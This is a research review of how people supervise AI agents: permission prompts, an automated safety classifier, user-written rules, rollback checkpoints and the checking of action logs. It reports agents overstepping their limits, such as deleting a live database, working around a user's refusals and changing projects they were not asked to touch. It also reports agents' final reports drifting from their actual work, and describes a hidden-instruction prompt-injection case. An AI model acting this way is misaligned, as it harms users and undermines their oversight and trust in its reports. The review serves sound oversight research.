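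Developers who review an agent's code carefully aren't necessarily careful with its permission prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 64% of whom often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, compared with 43% among the others. Knowing about such problems probably doesn't cause carelessness, but the result gives little reason to expect that warning people about risks would be enough to make them review prompts closely.

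### Auto mode: a classifier in place of the user

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative, auto mode, in which a language model classifier reviews actions instead of the user. Claude Code can read files, and edit those inside the project folder, without review, since developers can usually undo such edits through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier.

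It works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons more carefully about any action the first flags. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two together blocked 0.4%.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and malicious text on a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier also lacks some context. If the agent tries to cancel job 123, the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent found that number in a search or made it up.

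After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. A false alarm therefore usually means that the agent tries again without the user having to do anything. Claude Code returns to manual prompts after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Anthropic also tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It missed 17% of them, though the sample was small and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate* and found that it missed many cases when the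 instructions were ambiguous.

Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who reviewed every action carefully. Whether it makes the typical user safer depends on how carefully that user reviews permission prompts.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also measured how many of the same commands auto mode would block.

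The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people refused six that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | People refused | People approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
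| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

On these figures, if a person had to approve every command the classifier allowed, they would stop six more dangerous commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. They would also have to answer prompts for all the harmless commands. If people and the classifier made mistakes independently, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. They caught only six, which suggests that the commands the classifier wrongly allowed tended to look harmless to people too.

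Letting people overrule the classifier could be much worse. If they approved blocked commands as often as they did in the study, 800 of the 937 would run. People would probably be more careful if the prompt showed that the classifier had blocked the command, or if they saw only a few prompts a day. The study didn't test either arrangement. It is evidence against adding routine prompts after the classifier, but it doesn't show whether a person could help with a few difficult cases.

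The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits habituation, the tendency to respond less to something as it is repeated. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group or how it chose when the dangerous prompt appeared, so the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

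Fatigue during the session can't be the main reason testers missed dangerous commands, because they approved about five in six of them even early on. They may already have been in the habit of approving prompts. They also had little reason to be careful, since the test environment contained none of their own work. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. That is hard to reconcile with the testers' results unless people overestimate their own care or behave differently when their own files are at risk.

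Anthropic commissioned and published the study, and it sells the product that performed best. The results don't show how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. The classifier's 0.4% false-alarm rate suggests that it doesn't refuse everything, but that figure comes from a separate test of an earlier version.

The difference is large enough to make the ranking fairly believable anyway. If people working on their own projects refused dangerous commands four times as often as the testers did, they would still stop only 54% of them. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that automated review is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

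### Information missing from the prompt

People can also read a prompt carefully and still approve a harmful action, because the prompt shows a command rather than its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents that misused files or had weaknesses that could allow it. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a good decision. One prompt was for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. These are reports of failures, so they don't show how often a prompt prevented one.

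Sometimes knowing exactly what a command will do isn't enough to judge whether to approve it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoices into a report, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so the user can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

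Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
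| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising it around the consequence may have helped by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening.

Even with the plainest prompt, the volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, over three times the share that Anthropic's testers refused. The experiments used different requests and people, which probably explains part of the gap. Another likely reason is that half of the requests shown to the volunteers were unsafe, and judging them was the volunteers' only task. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones while doing other work, which is closer to ordinary use.

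Better prompts also take longer to answer. The consequence-based prompt took about 17 seconds longer than the short description. For someone who answers 100 prompts a day, that is 28 extra minutes, and nobody has shown that they would read the last prompt as carefully as the first. The extra information is easier to justify for a few important requests.

### Harm in real sessions

From May to June 2026, Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to let the company use their data. A language model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm, meaning damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live company database, occurred without an explicit request in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

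This comparison avoids the artificial test environment, but users chose their own mode. Some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes to live systems, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If, hypothetically, they flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto sessions, serious harm would appear in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto sessions, reversing the ranking. Without the share of sessions flagged in each mode, the comparison can't show which mode leads to less harm overall.

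Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, is a separate danger. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test three Claude models in auto mode, and none of its 720 attempted attacks succeeded. With the permission checks switched off, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. Nearly all the resistance in this test therefore came from the models themselves, so the test provides little evidence about what the classifier adds. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that auto mode could stop an attack in which the instructions for running a project's tests include downloading a malicious package.

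### Making people give a reason

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that designers should respond to approval fatigue by helping people review better instead of accepting that they review badly. They apply Bainbridge's argument about automation to agents and warn of a feedback loop. If developers count approvals as success when training a model, hurried approvals could teach it to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim.

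Mitchell and colleagues' main remedy for consequential actions is to make users think before approving. The program could prompt users to state the assumption behind their approval or the evidence that would change their mind. It could also have them record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or offer several options instead of a single action to accept or reject. The researchers also suggest planting known errors to check whether reviewers are still paying attention, much as Anthropic did with its testers. If a reviewer misses one, the employer could give them a break or a different task.

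They don't want a question attached to every prompt. Their proposals include limiting what needs approval and using automatic checks for whatever doesn't need human judgment. They differ from Anthropic on consequential actions, which auto mode leaves largely to the classifier and they would leave to a person who has to think about the decision.

Mitchell and colleagues did not run an experiment, so the case for their remedy rests on earlier research into cognitive forcing, which means designing interfaces that make people think before they decide. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI offered suggestions, some of them wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had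 to make their own choice first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more, so a forcing design may help least where people already pay the least attention.

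Ghosh and colleagues' experiment on AI plans is closer to the proposal, but it supports naming assumptions less strongly than it first appears. The reduction in overreliance was statistically significant only when compared with the what-if exercise, not with the control group's plain button.

A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, reports the lowest accuracy for the group that named assumptions. It reverses the order of all four groups and the finding that people were less accurate on flawed plans. The researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the experiment can't establish that naming assumptions works better than an ordinary button.

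Neither experiment involved dozens of approvals in the middle of other work. People might get used to a request for reasons as they do to a prompt, and type the same sentence each time. At 30 seconds each, writing reasons for 100 actions would also take 50 minutes, compared with two and a half minutes for five actions. Cognitive forcing therefore needs a reliable way to pick out the few actions that deserve it, and a classifier could do that. Anthropic's study design would suit a test of this combination. Some testers would work with the classifier alone, and others would also have to approve consequential actions, either with a button or with a written reason.

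### Auto mode becomes the default

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. Users who had chosen a different setting kept it, and auto mode was optional at first for large organisations and for developers who use Claude through its API. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

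In April, Wang and colleagues cited the industry's reliance on human approval as evidence that automated judgment was not yet good enough. Auto mode's new status weakens that argument, but not their point that only users know what they meant. Not knowing what users meant caused most of the classifier's known misses, in which it misjudged whether they had consented.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps on the same plans from the following week. Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode across all its products, but its published figures come only from Claude Code. They don't measure how often the check misses a harmful action when the user isn't a programmer and the work isn't code.

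## Standing rules and reversible steps: two alternatives to constant approval

Unlike auto mode, two other designs leave decisions about the agent's actions to the user but change when the user makes them. Standing rules let the user decide before the work starts which kinds of action the agent may take. With checkpoints, the agent goes ahead and the user can return to an earlier state if something goes wrong. Researchers tested both designs with people in 2026.

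### How a standing rule settles a request

A standing rule is a permission the user writes in advance to cover later requests of the same kind. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 21 agent products they examined let users write some kind of rule. In Claude Code, a rule can deny an action, allow it, or make the program ask. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match, even if a later match is narrower. A user who denies every command for Amazon's cloud service therefore can't allow a single harmless one.

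These rules name tools and commands, which mean little to people who don't program. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) instead tested rules about consequences in an experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. The rules covered spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. For each, the user chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never".

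A user might choose "never" for deletion and "ask me first" for spending. When the agent tries to delete a duplicate itinerary, the program blocks it without a prompt. When the agent wants to book a $35 ride to the airport, the program shows the user the details and waits for an answer. Adding the trip to the calendar belongs to none of the four categories, so it goes ahead. If several rules match an action, the strictest one applies. The user decides in advance only by choosing "do it automatically" or "never", because "ask me first" still requires an answer to every request.

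### A simulated day with 18 actions

Every participant supervised the same assistant through a scripted day of e-mail, travel and errands. Eleven of its actions were necessary for the day's stated goals, such as replying to a dinner invitation. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the task required. For example, the assistant tried to add $12 travel insurance, read recent bank transactions and announce publicly that the user was travelling.

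One group approved or refused every action. Another group saw only the actions that a language model referred to them. The model let eight of the 18 actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining participants wrote their four rules before the day began.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
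| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The group with rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, it blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the group with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the larger difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

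Required actions were rarely blocked in any group. Participants let through 94% of them when they had to approve every action and 97% with automated review. When users wrote the rules, those set to "never" blocked only 11 of 385 required actions.

Rules cut the number of prompts by about 40% compared with approving everything, but they didn't reliably save time. Writing the rules took roughly half a minute. Without that time, the group with rules would have averaged about 98 seconds, so the savings could add up over many days, as Yan expects. A session of about 11 minutes is too short to show whether people would keep their rules or how often they would need to change them.

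The automated review in this experiment also differed from Claude Code's auto mode because the model could refer an action but not block it. If it had blocked all ten actions it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three required actions: moving a promotional e-mail to the trash, booking the airport ride and deleting the duplicate itinerary. The 54% in the table therefore reflects how people answered prompts and is little evidence of the model's own judgment.

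Yan first assigned participants at random, then recruited more people for the group with rules because it was too small, so the final comparison is not fully randomized. In the original random sample, only 16 people had rules, but the differences were slightly larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points.

### Choosing to be asked

Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 participants chose it for all four categories. As a result, 199 of the 245 attempts at overreach triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. Another 15 attempts went ahead automatically, and "never" rules blocked the remaining 31.

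People with rules approved 67% of the overreach they saw in prompts, compared with 40% for people asked to approve every action and 46% for those with automated review. Selection could explain part of the difference, since the most cautious people may have chosen "never" and so avoided the prompts. But it can't explain why more overreach went ahead overall with rules, because that total includes everyone who chose "never". The number of prompts doesn't explain it either, as the group with automated review had nearly as many. Writing rules may make people feel that they have already dealt with the risk, but the experiment didn't test this.

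Participants may have welcomed some of the overreach. Nearly everyone who was asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and because the day was simulated, nobody had to pay for the insurance. Other approvals are harder to explain as preferences. Before the simulated day, participants had said what an assistant should never do in similar situations. When the assistant later asked about overreach of that kind, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases.

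People had good reason to choose "ask me first" because the categories were broad. Choosing "never" for all four would have blocked all seven cases of overreach, but also six of the 11 required actions. Private information was an exception, since both actions in that category were overreach and "never" wouldn't have blocked anything required. Even so, 23 of the 35 participants chose to be asked about it. They couldn't have known what the assistant would try. The category was also narrower than it sounds, since it didn't include searching the user's inbox for trip confirmations. A rule that covered the inbox could have stopped the assistant at its first step.

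Yan suggests that the interface could use repeated approvals to propose narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one particular person. Salerno and colleagues warn that people may approve the same thing repeatedly because they are tired or have a deadline, so an approval doesn't necessarily reflect a preference. Asking the user to confirm a proposed rule would reduce this problem, provided they read the proposal more carefully than the approval prompts.

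A real product would also have to sort every tool into the right category. Yan built a classifier for this but tested it separately, because the experiment used categories set by hand. The classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. Rules in a real product could therefore protect people less than those in the experiment did. Users might not notice, since participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control, with no reliable differences between them.

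### Within the permissions, beyond the task

Software professionals also have trouble with the limits of permissions. For their October 2026 study, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents did, yet 63% sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. The interviewees were most confident about what they could see, such as changes to files, and less sure how an agent decided when to ask for permission or what happened to their data.

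Practitioners judge a permission request largely by whether it fits the task, and about two thirds were less willing to grant one that didn't. But permissions usually specify where an agent may act, not what task the access is for. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Another found that agents with full permission sometimes created extra files and rewrote a project's README, the document that introduces it. In both cases, the agents stayed within their permissions but did more than the interviewee wanted.

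Refusing a request can be just as ambiguous. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on in another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. A user who refuses access to a password file may object only to opening that file, or to anything that requires the password. Salerno and colleagues want interfaces to let users say which they mean.

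Permissions also tend to grow. Wang and colleagues point out that each click on "always allow" gives the agent more freedom, and nothing in the products they examined systematically takes it away. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database, which they link to settings that gave it write access during development work. Commercial agents often let users change permissions later, but Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found that few of the 21 research proposals and open-source systems they surveyed allow this.

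### Checkpoints and locks in TaskVM

Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, describe TaskVM, a prototype interface for computer-use agents that records the results the user wants, the facts the agent must preserve, and what the applications currently show.

In one TaskVM example, the user wants to postpone a project briefing by a day. They enter the new date as a desired result and mark an existing flight booking to be preserved. The agent then changes the calendar and the team announcement. Before TaskVM marks the task as complete, a verifier, which uses the same language model separately, checks new screenshots against the user's entries. The task fails if the agent has moved the briefing but also changed the flight. The interviewee whose agent changed the wrong projects could have listed those projects to protect them, although the verifier can check only items that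 the user has listed and that are visible on screen.

TaskVM also saves checkpoints, which record the state of the task at a particular moment. They don't contain a copy of the applications, so the agent has to return to a checkpoint by undoing its own actions one by one. TaskVM divides actions into three classes. Suppose the user saves a checkpoint before the work starts, and the manager decides an hour later to keep the original date:

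| What the agent has done | Class | What happens in a rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Filled in a form without submitting it | Reversible | The agent clears the form |
| Announced the new date to the team | Compensatable | The agent sends a correction |
| Paid for a room on the new date | Irreversible | The payment stays, and TaskVM marks it as locked |

Before the rollback starts, TaskVM previews the steps it can restore and warns about those it can't. The lock shows the user that a rollback won't recover the money. It doesn't stop the agent from making a wrong payment, so the agent still needs another safeguard.

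The boundary between the classes isn't always clear. Yang and colleagues define a mistaken notification as compensatable, because the agent can send a cancellation, but in their user study they treat a sent chat message as irreversible. Either classification can make sense, since a correction may get everyone to a briefing on the right day, but they may already have read the first message.

Some users of Magentic-UI wanted to rerun a task from an earlier step, and coding agents already offer a limited form of this. Claude Code can rewind a session to a checkpoint, but according to Anthropic's documentation, this restores only files the agent edited directly. Rewinding won't bring back a file the agent deleted with a shell command.

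### How well the recovery worked

Yang and colleagues first tested TaskVM without users, on 36 tasks in simulated applications. They compared it with an agent that acted directly and one that planned first. All three ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. TaskVM completed 21 tasks correctly, the direct agent 18 and the planning agent 17.

This is weak evidence that TaskVM makes agents more reliable. TaskVM solved six tasks that the direct agent failed and failed three that the direct agent solved. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about half the time. TaskVM also took 2.2 times as long as the direct agent and three times as long as the planning agent.

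TaskVM had a clearer advantage in recovery, though there were few trials. It restored the earlier state in four of the six trials that required it. The other agents, which had no function for this, never did. All three systems failed all three tasks designed around irreversible actions.

### Trust rose, but understanding may not have

In the next stage, 37 people used both TaskVM and an ordinary chat interface, with three tasks in each. Most were students or researchers, and few had much experience with computer-use agents. The study used the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which researchers produce by hand what the interface appears to produce automatically. Participants watched recordings of an agent, and when they intervened, the researchers matched the intervention to a prepared continuation. The agent therefore made the same mistakes at the same points in both interfaces.

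| | TaskVM | Chat | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–7) | 5.54 | 4.36 | 0.003 |
| Perceived control over recovery (1–7) | 5.56 | 4.63 | 0.005 |
| Questions about the task answered correctly | 84.8% | 73.3% | 1.0 |
| Overconfidence (percentage points) | 13.2 | 25.8 | – |
| Median time to intervene | 85.3 s | 65.7 s | 0.44 |
| Workload (0–100) | 29.8 | 39.1 | 0.09 |

Trust and perceived control rose significantly with TaskVM, but the study doesn't establish that understanding did. The questions on understanding covered what the agent had already changed and what its current goal was. Participants answered them better with TaskVM than with the chat, but only eight people answered questions in both interfaces. Of those eight, three did better with TaskVM, two did better with the chat, and three did equally well in both.

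The overconfidence figure compares how sure people were of their answers with how often they got a whole set of three questions right. They were about 70% confident with both interfaces, but answered all three correctly in 12 of 21 cases (57%) with TaskVM and 9 of 20 (45%) with the chat. If two of those 12 cases had contained a mistake, the TaskVM rate would have been 48%, and most of the difference in overconfidence would have disappeared.

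Participants may have found TaskVM less tiring but slower to use than the chat, though neither difference was statistically significant. Eleven people used TaskVM's recovery controls to make 17 rollbacks in total, while two people made four with the chat. Most of the TaskVM rollbacks came in tasks where the researchers hadn't planned to ask for one.

The researchers also scored whether each participant's own intervention led to the right result. It did in 18 of 35 scored cases with each interface, but 36 of the 37 participants succeeded with exactly one of the two. Yang and colleagues attribute this to differences in individual behaviour. This pattern would almost never arise by chance, so the allocation of tasks or the scoring may have caused it. The equal rates are therefore poor evidence that people intervene equally well with both interfaces.

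The agent behaved identically in both conditions, so better work can't explain the higher trust. It can be reasonable to trust a system more if its mistakes are easier to undo, even when it makes just as many. But the study used recordings, so it couldn't test whether a real rollback would succeed, and TaskVM had failed to restore the earlier state in two of six automated trials. The study doesn't show which level of trust was better justified.

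Fourteen participants later returned to use TaskVM with a live agent on tasks they chose themselves. They reported a low workload, but most had already found TaskVM much less demanding than the chat, and this stage had no other interface for comparison. Some ran into agents that repeated actions or got stuck in loops, which the recorded sessions had left out. Two asked for the system to set checkpoints automatically or identify where problems were likely.

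### Actions that neither design covers

Standing rules depend on the user foreseeing what an agent might do, and checkpoints depend on the agent being able to undo it, so both can fail when an action is unforeseen and irreversible. Suppose a user lets an assistant send information automatically so that it can answer invitations. The assistant then posts publicly that the user is travelling, as the assistant in Yan's experiment tried to do. The rule permits the post, and although the user can delete it, anyone who has read it still knows that the house may be empty.

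The same problem arises in other kinds of work. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that restoring a local file doesn't withdraw a version already released, and that cancelling an action doesn't remove data someone has copied. It recommends more evidence and independent review before actions that are hard to repair. *Always-On Agents* (2026), which surveys agents that run continuously, describes rollback as the rarest capability, and as especially rare for outside effects such as payments.

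It can also be hard to tell in advance which actions can be undone. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 agent tools into five classes and provisionally labelled 115 as irreversible. When Sufi reviewed a sample with help from an AI system, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original labels, and 67 were more pessimistic about reversibility. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see an action or be able to reverse it.

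Whether an action can be undone also depends on the circumstances. In one of their tests, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. In another, the agent made a mistake in a file, and a second person then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the mistake but also erased the second person's work in all four test files. Merging the versions preserved that work, but when both edits were on the same line, a person had to resolve the conflict.

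A cautious program can treat every action it doesn't recognise as irreversible and ask the user first. Waghmare and Sufi built a classifier that does this. They applied one version of their approval rules to recordings of 1,209 ordinary agent runs and counted 1,904 requests for approval, or about 1.6 per run. Of the 770 runs in which the agent had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a prompt. Asking about unrecognised actions catches more of what the user didn't foresee, but the outcome again depends on how the user answers. When Yan's assistant asked to publish the travel post, 21% of the people who were asked about every action said yes, as did 48% of those whose own rules required it to ask.

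## Checking an agent's finished work: three studies of action logs

Users who wrongly approved an action, or never saw a request for approval, can still check the agent's work after it finishes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied how well people can do this with Magentic-UI's traces. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants used a live agent in one study and judged the results of finished runs in the other two.

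### Small errors in plausible answers

The live sessions also produced Magentic-UI's usability scores. The researchers checked the results by hand, excluding attempts that timed out or hit a technical fault.

| Task | Completed attempts | Incorrect | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in the cart | 9 | 1 | An item was missing |
| List all the tuna appetisers | 10 | 5 | The agent didn't scroll through the appetiser section |
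| Work out the saving from aquarium passes | 12 | 10 | The agent guessed a ticket price |

In the failed pizza order, the participant had added two side dishes. According to the trace, the cart held three items. The participant read this and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

In the aquarium task, the saving is the price of the family's tickets for four visits minus the price of the annual passes. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. If the estimate were $5 too high, the saving would be $20 too high, which could change the family's decision but wouldn't look odd.

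The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington state, whose residents can get different prices. Only two participants noticed. Magentic-UI had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. The researchers didn't count this assumption as an error, because they accepted any default choice that the participant hadn't ruled out. An attempt that counted as correct could therefore have given a Seattle family the wrong answer.

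The layout of each website seems to have determined whether the agent assumed the family were residents or visitors. On the aquarium's site, where residents must tick a box, the agent consistently treated them as visitors. On the Seattle Children's Museum's site, which lists all its prices on one page, it consistently treated them as residents. Someone comparing the two totals would have no way of knowing that they rested on opposite assumptions.

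### Where people looked

Four of the 12 participants focused on the final result rather than the trace, and another four looked further only if something in the result seemed wrong. This saves effort. Nine participants complained that the text, plans and screenshots were too long, too repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful steps. But if an agent guesses a ticket price, the total still looks normal, so people who wait for a suspicious result won't look for the guess. Three participants had doubts about how the agent was working but decided not to check.

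People who read only the final message depend on what the agent reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final messages with their logs, using a collection of 5,851 real sessions. The messages mentioned only about one in eleven of the agents' actions. Many of the missing actions were probably routine, such as opening a file, so a message that omits most actions isn't necessarily misleading.

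More worryingly, the further the agent's work departed from its plan, the more its final message tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. Users may therefore get the tidiest accounts of the runs that strayed from the plan. The study can't show how often the messages were false, because the language model that judged individual claims agreed with a human reader on only 55 of 99. The researchers drew no conclusions from its judgments.

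Deciding whether a result is correct can be hard even for someone who reads everything. At least seven of the 12 participants changed what they wanted after seeing some of the agent's work, for instance by adding dishes once they had seen the menu. One noticed that the agent had returned only five of the six tuna recipes but considered this "probably good enough". Three participants noticed that the aquarium's prices vary by day, and each wanted a different figure: the average, the highest or the weekend price. A more capable agent could find all the prices, but it would still have to learn which figure the user wanted.

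### A reasonable process can hide a wrong answer

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues next tried three shorter ways to present a finished run:

- **Flowchart** showed the main actions as boxes connected by arrows.
- **Citation** gave the answer in a short text with reasons and a brief account of the process. Clicking an underlined phrase opened the screenshot that supported it.
- **Specification** listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet, with a tick for each one completed, and the assumptions the agent had made. For a Friday train ticket, one requirement would be that the agent had searched for Friday trains.

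This was a Wizard-of-Oz study, so the researchers wrote the summaries and highlighted the screenshots by hand. They followed the agent's own account, even when it was wrong. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the live sessions, judged three answers with each display. Two of the three were wrong. The full trace was always available.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
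| Judged wrong answers correctly | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Judged correct answers correctly | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per answer | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |

These figures are a weak basis for ranking the displays because the tasks differed between displays. People judged wrong answers correctly in 15 of 23 cases with Specification and nine of 23 with Flowchart. Since about 12 people judged each answer, one unusually easy or difficult task could account for the whole difference. The researchers also decided during the study that "insufficient information" was a valid verdict for some tasks.

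Six participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. Four were reassured because the display showed evidence, though the evidence didn't support the answer.

A flowchart of the aquarium task could show the agent looking up ticket and pass prices and subtracting one total from the other. Those are the right steps, but the flowchart would not show that the agent guessed the youth price. The professionals who reviewed data analyses in the study by Ma and colleagues had the same difficulty.

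Leaving out the process isn't a good solution either. Six participants used it to find errors or gaps, and some felt lost when Specification separated the requirements from the order of events. Participants opened the full trace eight times with Specification, four times with Flowchart and twice with Citation. When eight participants ranked the displays by how well they would support checking, Magentic-UI's original trace came first on average, although the full group of 12 had ranked it last in overall preference.

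Experiments with chatbots support the warning about process. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people an AI model's reasoning in six formats, sometimes with a planted error. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they found errors more easily in plain step-by-step reasoning. They also raised more false alarms with the formats they preferred. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who agreed with a model's answer trusted it more and detected fewer flaws in its reasoning.

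Presenting the case against an answer, as well as the case for it, may help people tell correct answers from wrong ones. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 people difficult science and maths problems with AI answers, half of them wrong. Those who saw only the answer accepted about 61% of the correct answers and 53% of the wrong ones. Adding an argument for the answer raised these figures to 75% and 58%. With arguments for and against, people accepted 68% of the correct answers and 47% of the wrong ones.

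Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only the two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures are less clear-cut, since traces raised acceptance of correct answers to 76% but hardly changed acceptance of wrong ones, and overall accuracy was 60.4% with both traces and two-sided arguments. Each group judged wrong answers only about 100 times, so the drop in acceptance of those answers from 53% to 47% could easily be due to chance.

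### Requirements and assumptions linked to the trace

For the controlled experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist from Specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it, and assumptions appeared in a separate list. Clicking the evidence icons beside an item took the user to the relevant text or screenshot and highlighted the important part. For the aquarium task, such a list could show the assumption about where the family lived, which nearly everyone had missed in the live sessions.

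Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from an agent running on GPT-5, four with the new design and four with a copy of Magentic-UI's trace. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers varied the order of the interfaces and which tasks went with each. Participants could use a web browser and had about five minutes per answer. The counts of caught and accepted answers below are calculated from the paper's averages.

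| | Magentic-UI's trace | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Correct answers accepted (of 24) | 22 | 24 |
| All correct judgements (of 48) | 35 | 37 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after catching a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence after accepting a correct answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

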